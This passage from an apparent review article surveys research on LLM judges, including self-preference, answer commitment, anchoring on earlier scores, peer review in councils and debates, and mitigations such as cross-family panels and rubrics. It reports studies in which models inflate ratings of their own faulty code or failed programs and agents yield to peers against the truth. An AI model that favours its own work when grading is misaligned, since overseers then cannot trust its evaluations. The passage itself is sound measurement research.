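This increase may have little to do with a bias toward the model's own work. The prompt said that the model had produced the reasoning when asked the same question, but not that the researchers had instructed it to argue for a wrong option. The model therefore had some reason to doubt its current answer, since it appeared to have reached a different one before.

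Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had almost no effect when models rated the security risk of faulty code in a fresh context. A given judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt credited the code to the judge, credited it to another model or named no author. The results may differ from those of the other two experiments because the label in the code test only named the code's author, while the labels in the other two affected whether the model seemed to have already taken a position on the question.

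### Moving the same text between turns

A model can also treat an answer as its own because it appears in the model's turn of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Across six open models on MMLU, moving the answer from the user's turn to the model's raised average confidence by 15.8 points when measured by the probability the model gave to "true", by 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and by 26.8 when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". On the same measures, GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively.

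The researchers tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers placed in the model's turn were wrong, and many were probably not ones it would have chosen. Placing an answer in the model's turn can therefore raise its confidence in that answer even when the model never gave it. The wording may have added to the effect, because the prompt for percentages used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

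Position also affects whether a model corrects a mistake without being asked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One of the simplest examples was an answer of 3 to the sum 1 + 1. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer from each starting point, then calculated what he called the self-correction blind spot:

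blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own turn / success rate with the error in the user's turn)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models could often correct the error but didn't start to without the prompt.

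Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example had no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a slightly negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own turn slightly more often. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

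The blind spot is weaker evidence about judging than about revising. The model had to reply when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own turn, it could just finish the reply, and nobody had asked it to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role attached to the text from its position in the conversation, and limits his claims to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

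The planted errors also make the effect look larger than it may be in ordinary use. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an answer to another turn therefore helps a model catch some errors, but it still misses many.

Khullar and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary grading because they explicitly asked for a rating. Models wrote patches (code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, whose tests determined which patches worked. The judge rated each patch for correctness in three settings. It saw the patch in a user's message in a fresh context, saw it in its own previous turn, or wrote and rated it in a single reply.

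The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every working patch above every faulty one scores 1.

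| Where the judge saw its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's message in a fresh context | 0.99 |
| Its own previous turn | 0.92 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The judge ordered about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the fresh context, about 8 in 100 when the patch was in the judge's previous turn, and 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same reply.

The drop in AUROC means that the judge ranked working patches above faulty ones less often. The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working patches, and no new pass mark can fully correct that. If every rating had risen by two points, AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have kept out the extra faulty patches by raising the pass mark by two points.

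In a second comparison from the same study, a different model had written the patch in the judge's own turn, and AUROC was still 0.99. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias depends on the judge having actually written the patch. But this result is harder to interpret because the judge changed as well as the author. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in this comparison, while GPT-5 rated its own in the other one. (The paper's text, unlike the caption to its graph, describes Sonnet as the judge in both.) Sonnet may have been better than GPT-5 at spotting GPT-5's mistakes.

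Another part of the study avoids this problem by comparing each judge with itself. For every pairing of judge and author, the researchers measured how much the judge's rating of a patch changed when they moved the patch from a fresh context into the judge's own turn. Ratings rose mostly when the judge and author were the same model. This fits commitment better than a general effect of position, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that position alone could raise confidence in short answers.

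Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating code, and found that more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. They tested this on ratings of security risk, so the result may not hold for ratings of correctness. Tsui's results for reasoning models are more encouraging, but those models had been trained to correct themselves while writing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was rating code it had already finished.

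### Reviewing work in the same conversation or a new one

If an earlier answer biases a model's review, a new conversation should help, though the practical gain may be small. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new session containing only the finished work.

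Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found. The new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, and the difference between it and the new session was statistically significant.

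The new session's advantage would have been significant if Song had included all three runs of the original-session review, but he left one out because he couldn't verify its records. The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself, so the test may miss some of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

The original session may also mislead a judge for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a model passed answers at similar rates whether it judged its own answer immediately after giving it or acted as an outside judge that could see the reasoning. Both rates differed significantly from those of judges that couldn't see the reasoning. The visible reasoning therefore seemed to matter more than who had written it. A new session helps with this problem only if it also leaves out the old reasoning.

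### Scores left over from an earlier evaluation

The judge may also see an earlier verdict in the conversation, such as the previous score when a writing tool repeatedly revises and regrades a text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, which each judge scored from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. The prompt had three versions. The first gave no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third added to that description an attempt number and a random previous score below 4.

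Each judge scored each text 100 times under each prompt at four temperature settings, making 192,000 attempted evaluations. The table shows how much the average score and the share of passes changed when the judge saw the full history instead of none.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
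| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score was entirely below zero. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole texts, because repeated evaluations of the same 20 texts give little information about other texts.

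The scores moved towards the earlier ones, but the earlier numbers may not have caused the shift. The judges were also told that the text was a revision and which attempt it was. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when it was told only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 with the full history. The drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have responded more to the sign that the text had already failed than to the earlier score.

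On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The researchers didn't test earlier scores above the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have made the verdict more favourable.

This is anchoring, but the prompt never presented the earlier score as the judge's own. It also didn't say that the score was random, and a real earlier score would have been useful evidence about the text, so the shift was partly reasonable. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the shift exceeded what such evidence would justify.

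A second test used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes by how well they complied with the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the full history with the wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a made-up wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

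Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history removed the average loss of accuracy on these 219 messages. The same warning did not help on the summary, where the score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Making the judge reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63 points.

### From revising an answer to judging someone else's

None of these experiments had a model answer a question and then grade someone else's answer with its own still in the conversation. Applying their results to that situation is an inference, and some of the results support it better than others.

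The change-of-mind experiment is the closest match to this setup. If the judge has answered 17, a candidate's answer of 11 is like opposing advice, and the judge can't accept it without giving up its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the 17 in the conversation would make the judge reject more answers that differ from it. As with answer-first judging, whether that helps would depend on whether 17 is correct.

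The overreaction to disagreement could also carry over, with the opposite effect. GPT-4o gave up a visible answer more than four times in five when the adviser disagreed, so a correct 17 in the conversation might not stop it from accepting a wrong 11. Unlike the fictitious adviser's advice, a candidate answer usually includes working and has no stated accuracy. Good working might persuade the judge more than the adviser did, or it might let the judge find the mistake.

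Ratings of a model's own work are weaker evidence of how it judges other answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that greater confidence in one answer doesn't mean less confidence in competing answers. When they added up a model's confidence in the four options of a question, the average total was 135% to 243% with the options in the user's turn and 198% to 315% with them in the model's turn, depending on how they measured confidence. A judge could therefore overrate its own answer of 17 without giving the other answer, 11, a lower rating. The higher ratings that Khullar and colleagues found for a model's own faulty code don't imply lower ratings for other models' code either.

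An earlier answer can also affect a judgement about something else. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and measured how it changed the odds of the model's answer to a second, different question. The first answer affected the second even though the conversation contained no request for consistency, and the effect depended on the model's size and training. The main test used opinion-survey questions, so it is only indirect evidence about grading. Still, it suggests a risk for judges that grade many answers in one conversation, where every earlier verdict stays in the conversation.

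This inference would be easy to test using the conditions described earlier, with the judge's answer of 17 left in its own turn instead of labelled as a reference. If a model's commitment to its own answer also affects how it judges other answers, the judge should reject the answer of 11 more often than when the user quotes the same 17 as another model's answer.

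## Models that answer a question and then review each other

In some systems, several models answer the same question, and each then ranks all the answers or revises its own after reading the others. Developers use these systems to avoid relying on a single judge that may favour its own work, but every reviewer has also written one of the answers.

### What each reviewer sees

Li, Patel and Du (2023) proposed peer ranking in *PRD*. Five models answered 80 open-ended questions and then compared the answers in pairs, including pairs that contained their own.

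Larger groups of this kind are called councils. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models gave advice on 100 personal dilemmas. All 20 then compared each model's advice with that of one member, Qwen1.5-32B. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), six models each ranked all six answers, which were shown in shuffled order.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a small program called LLM Council, in which four models answer a user's question and review the anonymised answers. A "chairman" model then uses the answers and reviews to write the final reply. Accounts differ on whether each reviewer also sees its own answer. VentureBeat describes each model as reading its counterparts' answers, while the software company VirtusLab says each model's own answer is included. The default chairman, Gemini 3, is also a council member, so it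 weighs its own answer against the other three.

In multi-agent debate, models called agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. An agent that adopts a peer's answer has in effect judged it better than its own, even though it gives no grade. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares an ordinary debate with one that hides which agent wrote each answer.

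| Set-up | Does the reviewer see its own answer? | Does the prompt identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer ranking (Li and colleagues) | In pairs that include it | No |
| Language Model Council (Zhao and colleagues) | In pairs that include it | No, and the model has no memory of writing it |
| Full ranking (Gao and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Karpathy's LLM Council | Accounts differ | No |
| Ordinary debate | Yes | Yes |
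| Anonymised debate (Choi and colleagues) | Yes | No |

### What happens to votes for oneself

Peer ranking keeps the votes that models cast for their own answers, but gives more weight to reviewers that do well as contestants:

score of a contestant = sum over reviewers of (reviewer's weight × contestant's win rate according to that reviewer)

All reviewers start with equal weights. Each model's score as a contestant then becomes its new weight as a reviewer, rescaled so that the worst model gets zero and the weights add up to 1. This repeats until the weights stop changing. GPT-4 ended with 48.8% of the weight and Claude with 37.7%.

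GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate of 85.6%, compared with 82.2% from human raters. Its self-reviews carried 48.8% of the weight in its combined score of 80.2%, which implies that the other reviewers together put its win rate at about 75%. They underrated GPT-4 by about twice as much as it overrated itself, so removing its self-reviews would have moved the score further from the human one. Li and colleagues report that setting self-weights to zero did make the results worse.

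The method assumes that models that give better answers are also better reviewers. That was roughly true for maths and factual questions in the experiments described earlier, but Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well a model advised on the dilemmas and how well it judged. Where the assumption fails, a model with good answers and poor judgement strongly influences its own score.

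Twelve of the 20 models in that council rated their own advice higher than the council did. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because if each model were equally likely to overrate or underrate itself, 12 or more would overrate themselves about a quarter of the time. Leaving out the self-graded comparisons barely changed the ranking. Each model casts only one of the 20 votes on its own answers, so even a strong bias has little effect on the total.

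Self-votes matter more in a group of six. Gao and colleagues compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank from its peers, on three sets of questions. On average, models ranked themselves 0.38 places higher than their peers did, but there were exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own maths answers lower than its peers did, at an average of 3.2 compared with 2.6.

The researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees with the reviewers on the fewest pairs, and concluded that this greatly reduces the effect of self-preference. Removing the self-votes left the models in the same order on two of the three sets. But on the maths set, the newest GPT-4o came first with self-votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first without them. The method can also give a self-vote more influence than simple averaging would. On general questions,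 GPT-4o's own vote improved its combined rank by 0.31 places, but would have improved its simple average by only 0.07.

Hiding names may do little in such councils. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had a panel of models rate cybersecurity plans that the same models had written, then swapped the names on the plans. Putting a reviewer's own name on another model's plan changed the plan's score by 0.0 on average. In the story-ingredient experiment, by contrast, a false label raised scores by half a point. A reviewer may also identify its own answer without a name. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output, and self-preference was stronger for the outputs they correctly claimed as their own. But a judge may claim an answer simply because it agrees with it.

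Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, let a model challenge another model's answer but not judge the challenge. Eight models each wrote 44 maths questions with their own answers, and the other seven attempted them. The model that wrote a question could then challenge an attempt by pointing to a specific error. The other six models voted on the challenge, and people decided it if the vote wasn't unanimous.

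Those six had also answered the question themselves, but they only had to decide whether the alleged error was real, which seems to depend much less on solving the problem. The models agreed with GPT-5.4, whose verdicts the researchers treated as correct, on 88% to 96% of critiques, while they answered anywhere from 16% to 99% of the questions correctly.

### Keeping an answer or yielding to a peer

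Choi and colleagues measured the pull of an agent's own answer in debates between five copies of the same model, where each agent read one peer's answer. They looked at cases where the two disagreed and defined two rates:

conformity = share of cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer

obstinacy = share of cases in which the agent repeats its own

The rates needn't add up to 100%, because the agent can also switch to a third answer. A high conformity rate doesn't prove deference, since the agent may have found the peer's answer more convincing. To separate the two, the researchers model the agent as having an amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added depends on whose answer it is:

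conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own) + (weight of peer − weight of self)] / total

Suppose an agent that answered 17 to the bus problem has 3 units of belief in 17 and 1 in 11, its peer's answer. If its own answer adds 1 unit and the peer's adds 2, the totals are 4 and 3. The agent then keeps 17 with probability 4/7 and switches to 11 with probability 3/7, so the probability of switching minus the probability of keeping is −14 percentage points. If removing the labels makes each answer add 1.5 units, the totals become 4.5 and 2.5 and the difference is −29 points. The labels therefore moved the difference about 14 points towards the peer's answer, though the agent was still more likely to keep its own. The researchers call this change the identity bias coefficient. It is positive if the labels shift the agent towards the peer's answer and negative if they shift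 it towards its own.

When two copies of one model disagree and their answers are not labelled by author, both copies choose between the same two texts. If both pick the same answer, one has switched to the other's answer (conformity) and the other has kept its own (obstinacy). Conformity and obstinacy should therefore be equal on average, which gives a useful check.

The table shows the results for medical questions from MMLU.

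| Model | With labels: yields / keeps | Without labels: yields / keeps | Identity bias coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% | +58 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% | +41 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% | +31 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% | +20 points |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% | −2 points |

Across five models and four benchmarks, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, meaning that an agent was usually more likely to abandon its own answer when it knew which one that was. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models overreact to disagreement, although their models held firmly to a visible answer when nobody disagreed. The smaller coefficients may be noise, because without labels the gap between conformity and obstinacy ranged from −16 to +11 points when it should have been near zero.

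Some of the effect may come from the prompt rather than from deference. The ordinary prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the "other agents' opinions" second, with an instruction to write an updated response that considered "these agents' opinions". An agent could reasonably interpret this wording as an instruction to give the peer's answer more weight. The anonymised prompt put both answers under one heading in random order, so it changed the order and the apparent instruction as well as the labels.

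Removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than useful ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one 64% less often after reading a peer's wrong answer, while agents with a wrong answer corrected themselves 15% less often after reading a peer's right answer. Yet the debates' accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that no change should be expected, because in their mathematical model of debate the probability of each answer stays the same on average from round to round. But their model doesn't account for the quality of an argument, so it leaves out the main way a debate could help.

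An agent's earlier verdict can bias it in a similar way. In a second method from Li and colleagues, two reviewers judged a pair of answers separately and then discussed their verdicts. GPT-4 kept its verdict when the other reviewer disagreed in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76. Reviewers also changed their minds less often when they spoke first. Reminding each reviewer of its role slightly improved agreement with human raters in this method, so labels aren't harmful in every discussion.

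### Counting changed answers

An agent can fail by rejecting a peer's better answer or by abandoning its own correct one. The share of answers that change doesn't show how often either failure happens. In this invented example, each agent disagrees with a peer 100 times. Its own answer is right in 50 cases and the peer's is right in the other 50.

| Agent | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Unchanged | Correct answers abandoned | Better answers refused | Final accuracy |
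|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 80 | 4% | 64% | 66% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 18 | 2 | 80 | 36% | 96% | 34% |

All three agents change 20% of their answers, but A improves, C gets worse and B ends where it began. The failures may not show in final accuracy either. An agent that never yielded would reject every better answer and one that always yielded would abandon every correct answer, but both would finish at 50%, like B.

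In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), Qwen3-8B agents debated MATH-500 problems. In an ordinary debate, agents with the right answer gave in to a wrong majority 51.4% of the time, and agents with a wrong answer adopted a right majority's answer 73.9% of the time. A variant called CortexDebate lowered the first rate to 23.3%, but it also lowered the second to 59.6%, and overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.3%. The paper's own method, which regulates how agents influence one another, lowered the first rate, raised the second, and raised accuracy to 85.0%.

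Agents also change answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately, then studied 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. In each case, the agent answered again under three conditions: with no peer information, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning.

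Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases when they saw nothing from their peers, 47% when they saw their peers' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Without the no-peer condition, all of these changes would have seemed to result from the debate. The table divides the changes by apparent cause. An agent counts as following its peers only if it had kept its answer in the previous conditions.

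| Apparent cause | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering again without peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The agents in the middle row look almost indifferent to the truth partly because many of the wrong ones had no right answer to adopt. Of the agents that had kept their answers without peers, 1,466 were right, and 920 were wrong but had at least one right peer. The right ones switched to a peer's wrong answer 20% of the time, and the wrong ones switched to a right answer 38% of the time. Agents with more support for their own answer are less likely to switch, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the rates were 24% and 33%. The agents could therefore tell right from wrong to some extent, but about two thirds of the wrong agents with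 a right peer didn't switch to the right answer.

Reading peers' reasoning improved individual answers but not the group's decision. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after models reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

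These rates vary a lot between models. Without peer information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rates also depend on the instruction. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

### Yielding without changing one's mind

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may not have dropped its own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for the original answer in the model's internal activity, using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, a model has to identify the country where a scientist was born before it can name that country's capital. If an agent switches to the majority's answer but its internal activity still represents the country behind its first answer, the first answer may still be influencing it.

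Three of the four models tested represented both their original intermediate fact and the one behind their peers' answer. In a follow-up that hid or removed the agent's earlier answer from the conversation, agents that had given in to their peers still represented the original fact in all four models. They must have worked it out again from the question, as a judge in the no-answer condition may do.

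This makes agreement at the end of a debate weak evidence that the agents found the winning answer more convincing, but it doesn't prove that they still believed their first answer, because a model can represent a fact while rejecting it.

### Why models answer separately first

Councils and debates usually begin with separate answers so that one early mistake doesn't spread to everyone. Suppose five models each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If the first model announces its answer and the other four copy it, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time. Separate answers also preserve a correct minority view long enough for the other models to examine it.

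None of these studies tests the argument directly. A direct test would compare groups that shared answers before every model had made a first attempt with groups that answered separately. Hao and colleagues come closest, because they recorded separate first answers and then measured how sharing affected them.

Their results suggest that sharing answers early could be harmful. In one experiment, they used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents this responsive to their peers saw the others' answers before giving their own, they would add little independent information, and a single correct peer would rarely overcome a wrong majority.

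However, answering separately helped only slightly in this experiment. A vote among the five first answers was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single answer. The agents were all copies of GPT-4o and gave the same answer on 79% of the questions, so they had little diversity to preserve by answering separately.

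## Ways to reduce the influence of the judge's own answer

An evaluator can change the judge, what it sees, how it gives its verdict and how the scores are processed afterwards. If the judge is an open model, the evaluator can also alter its internal activity. Hiding who wrote each answer is the easiest step, but a judge can still favour anonymous answers that agree with its own.

### Keeping a model away from its own answers

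If a model never judges its own answers, it can't recognise its own text or favour it. But it may still favour other models that reach the answer it would give. In the councils described earlier, removing self-votes barely changed a ranking produced by 20 models, but it changed the winner in one of three rankings produced by six models.

A model from the same family makes a poor replacement judge. Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs would pass particular tests. When GPT-5's own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that they had passed 38% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for models from other families. GPT-oss-120B, also made by OpenAI, made this mistake for about 30% of GPT-5's failures (calculated from the study's ratios). Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B would therefore have removed only a small part of the leniency, so it seems safer to exclude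 the whole family.

Excluding models also means that different judges score different answers, which can skew the results if some judges are stricter. Suppose four models write equally good answers, and three of them give every answer 4 out of 5 while the fourth gives every answer 3. If no model scores itself, the strict judge's own answer averages 4.0 and the others average 3.67, so the strict judge ranks first. Subtracting each judge's average score from its scores before combining them largely removes this advantage.

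### Panels from several model families

A panel of judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has, as in the council of 20 models. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from five families. On the programming tests, this cut the self-preference ratio described earlier from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the set of simple instructions, none of the five changes was statistically significant.

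The researchers conclude that a panel reduces self-preference without eliminating it, but much of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 may instead be due to its failures being hard to spot. An answer needs three of the panel's five votes to pass, so GPT-5 could pass one of its own failures only if at least two judges from other families also passed it. The panel's ratios for the weaker Gemma and Llama models were 0.41 and 0.48, probably because their failures were easier to spot.

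Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their other conclusion, that a panel's effectiveness depends on having accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, judges from different families. The analysis predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's own ratio, and it associates more accurate judges with *higher* ratios.

### Why a panel fails when its members share mistakes

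A vote corrects a mistake only if most of the judges don't make it, so the gain from voting described earlier depends on the judges making different mistakes. If five judges all misread the harder bus problem, they will all get 17 and reject the correct answer, 11.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one chosen by most of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the average correlation between pairs of models, *φ*. A standard formula from survey sampling then gives the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

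effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of these mistakes were on items where people also disagreed. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On an actual judging task, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99.

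Using one judge per family didn't help. The best judges from the seven families were worth 1.93 votes, partly because there were fewer of them and they tended to fail on the same items. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered somewhat more on the judging task. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

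On the judging task, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. A panel can still be useful, because an evaluator needs correct labels to find out which member is best. On the first set of sentence pairs, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as its best member's and 4.5 points above the average member's.

### Giving the judge a rubric or an official answer

A rubric lists what an answer must contain, so the judge has less to decide for itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested rubrics on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. The rubrics included the official answer where the examiners had published one.

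Lin found no self-preference. Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. The test included only one model per family, so it can't distinguish a preference for one's own answers from a preference for one's family, but neither appeared.

Lin then regraded twelve of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from who graded them, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the detailed criteria added almost nothing. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Judges could still tell the answers to a maths question apart, probably because they could solve it themselves, but they mostly couldn't do so on questions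 that required the official answer. Extra reasoning effort, which had made no difference before, now brought the judges closer to the scores they gave with the full rubric. Apparently, the judges had been using the official answer in place of their own.

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when code could check every requirement. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude's.

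The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because a judge can have an objective requirement to check and still not know the right answer. When a judge decides whether its own program passes a test, it can misread the problem a second time. Lin's judges mostly had an official answer to compare with. On IFEval, where a judge can often check a requirement just by reading the text, the evidence that GPT-5 favoured itself was much weaker. This explanation is an inference, since Lin didn't report self-preference with the official answers removed.

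The measures also differ. GPT-5 failed only about 6% of the programming tests, so marking 38% of those failures as passes instead of 1.9% raises its overall pass rate by about 2 percentage points. A twentyfold ratio can therefore correspond to a small difference in average scores. Lin compared average scores and did not report a margin of error. The choice of models may also matter, because Claude judges had much lower ratios than GPT-5 in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

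Where no official answer exists, the wording of a rubric may still help. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on requirements about communication and emergency referrals. Requirements that described a fault to penalise, rather than a merit to reward, also slightly increased self-preference.

### Judging one quality at a time

Another approach is to change the question the judge is asked while keeping the same judge and answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first measured self-preference without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

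Each of the twenty then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline is how often the judge picks a given answer both times when it compares equally good answers from two other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

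Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although the researchers say it does. Suppose a judge likes lists and always writes them, while half of the other models' answers are lists. It will pick its own answer over every answer without a list and over half of those with one, so it picks its own 75% of the time. Between two answers by other models, it will pick a given one 50% of the time. Its measured bias is therefore 25 points, even though it would favour anybody's list. The paired answers are also only roughly equal in quality. When three experts grouped answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

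Yang and colleagues asked four of the most biased judges to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. This was meant to give a familiar style less chance to sway the whole verdict. The bias fell by an average of 31.5%, but LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was under 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning was less effective and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

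It isn't clear why the method worked. The paper describes a majority vote across the five qualities, but the printed prompt has the judge output only a single letter, so there are no votes to count. Comparing accuracy separately also can't help when the judge is wrong about which answer is accurate.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

An evaluator can also leave the verdicts alone and adjust the ratings that they produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, did this for Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a model gains points for each win and loses points for each defeat:

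new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

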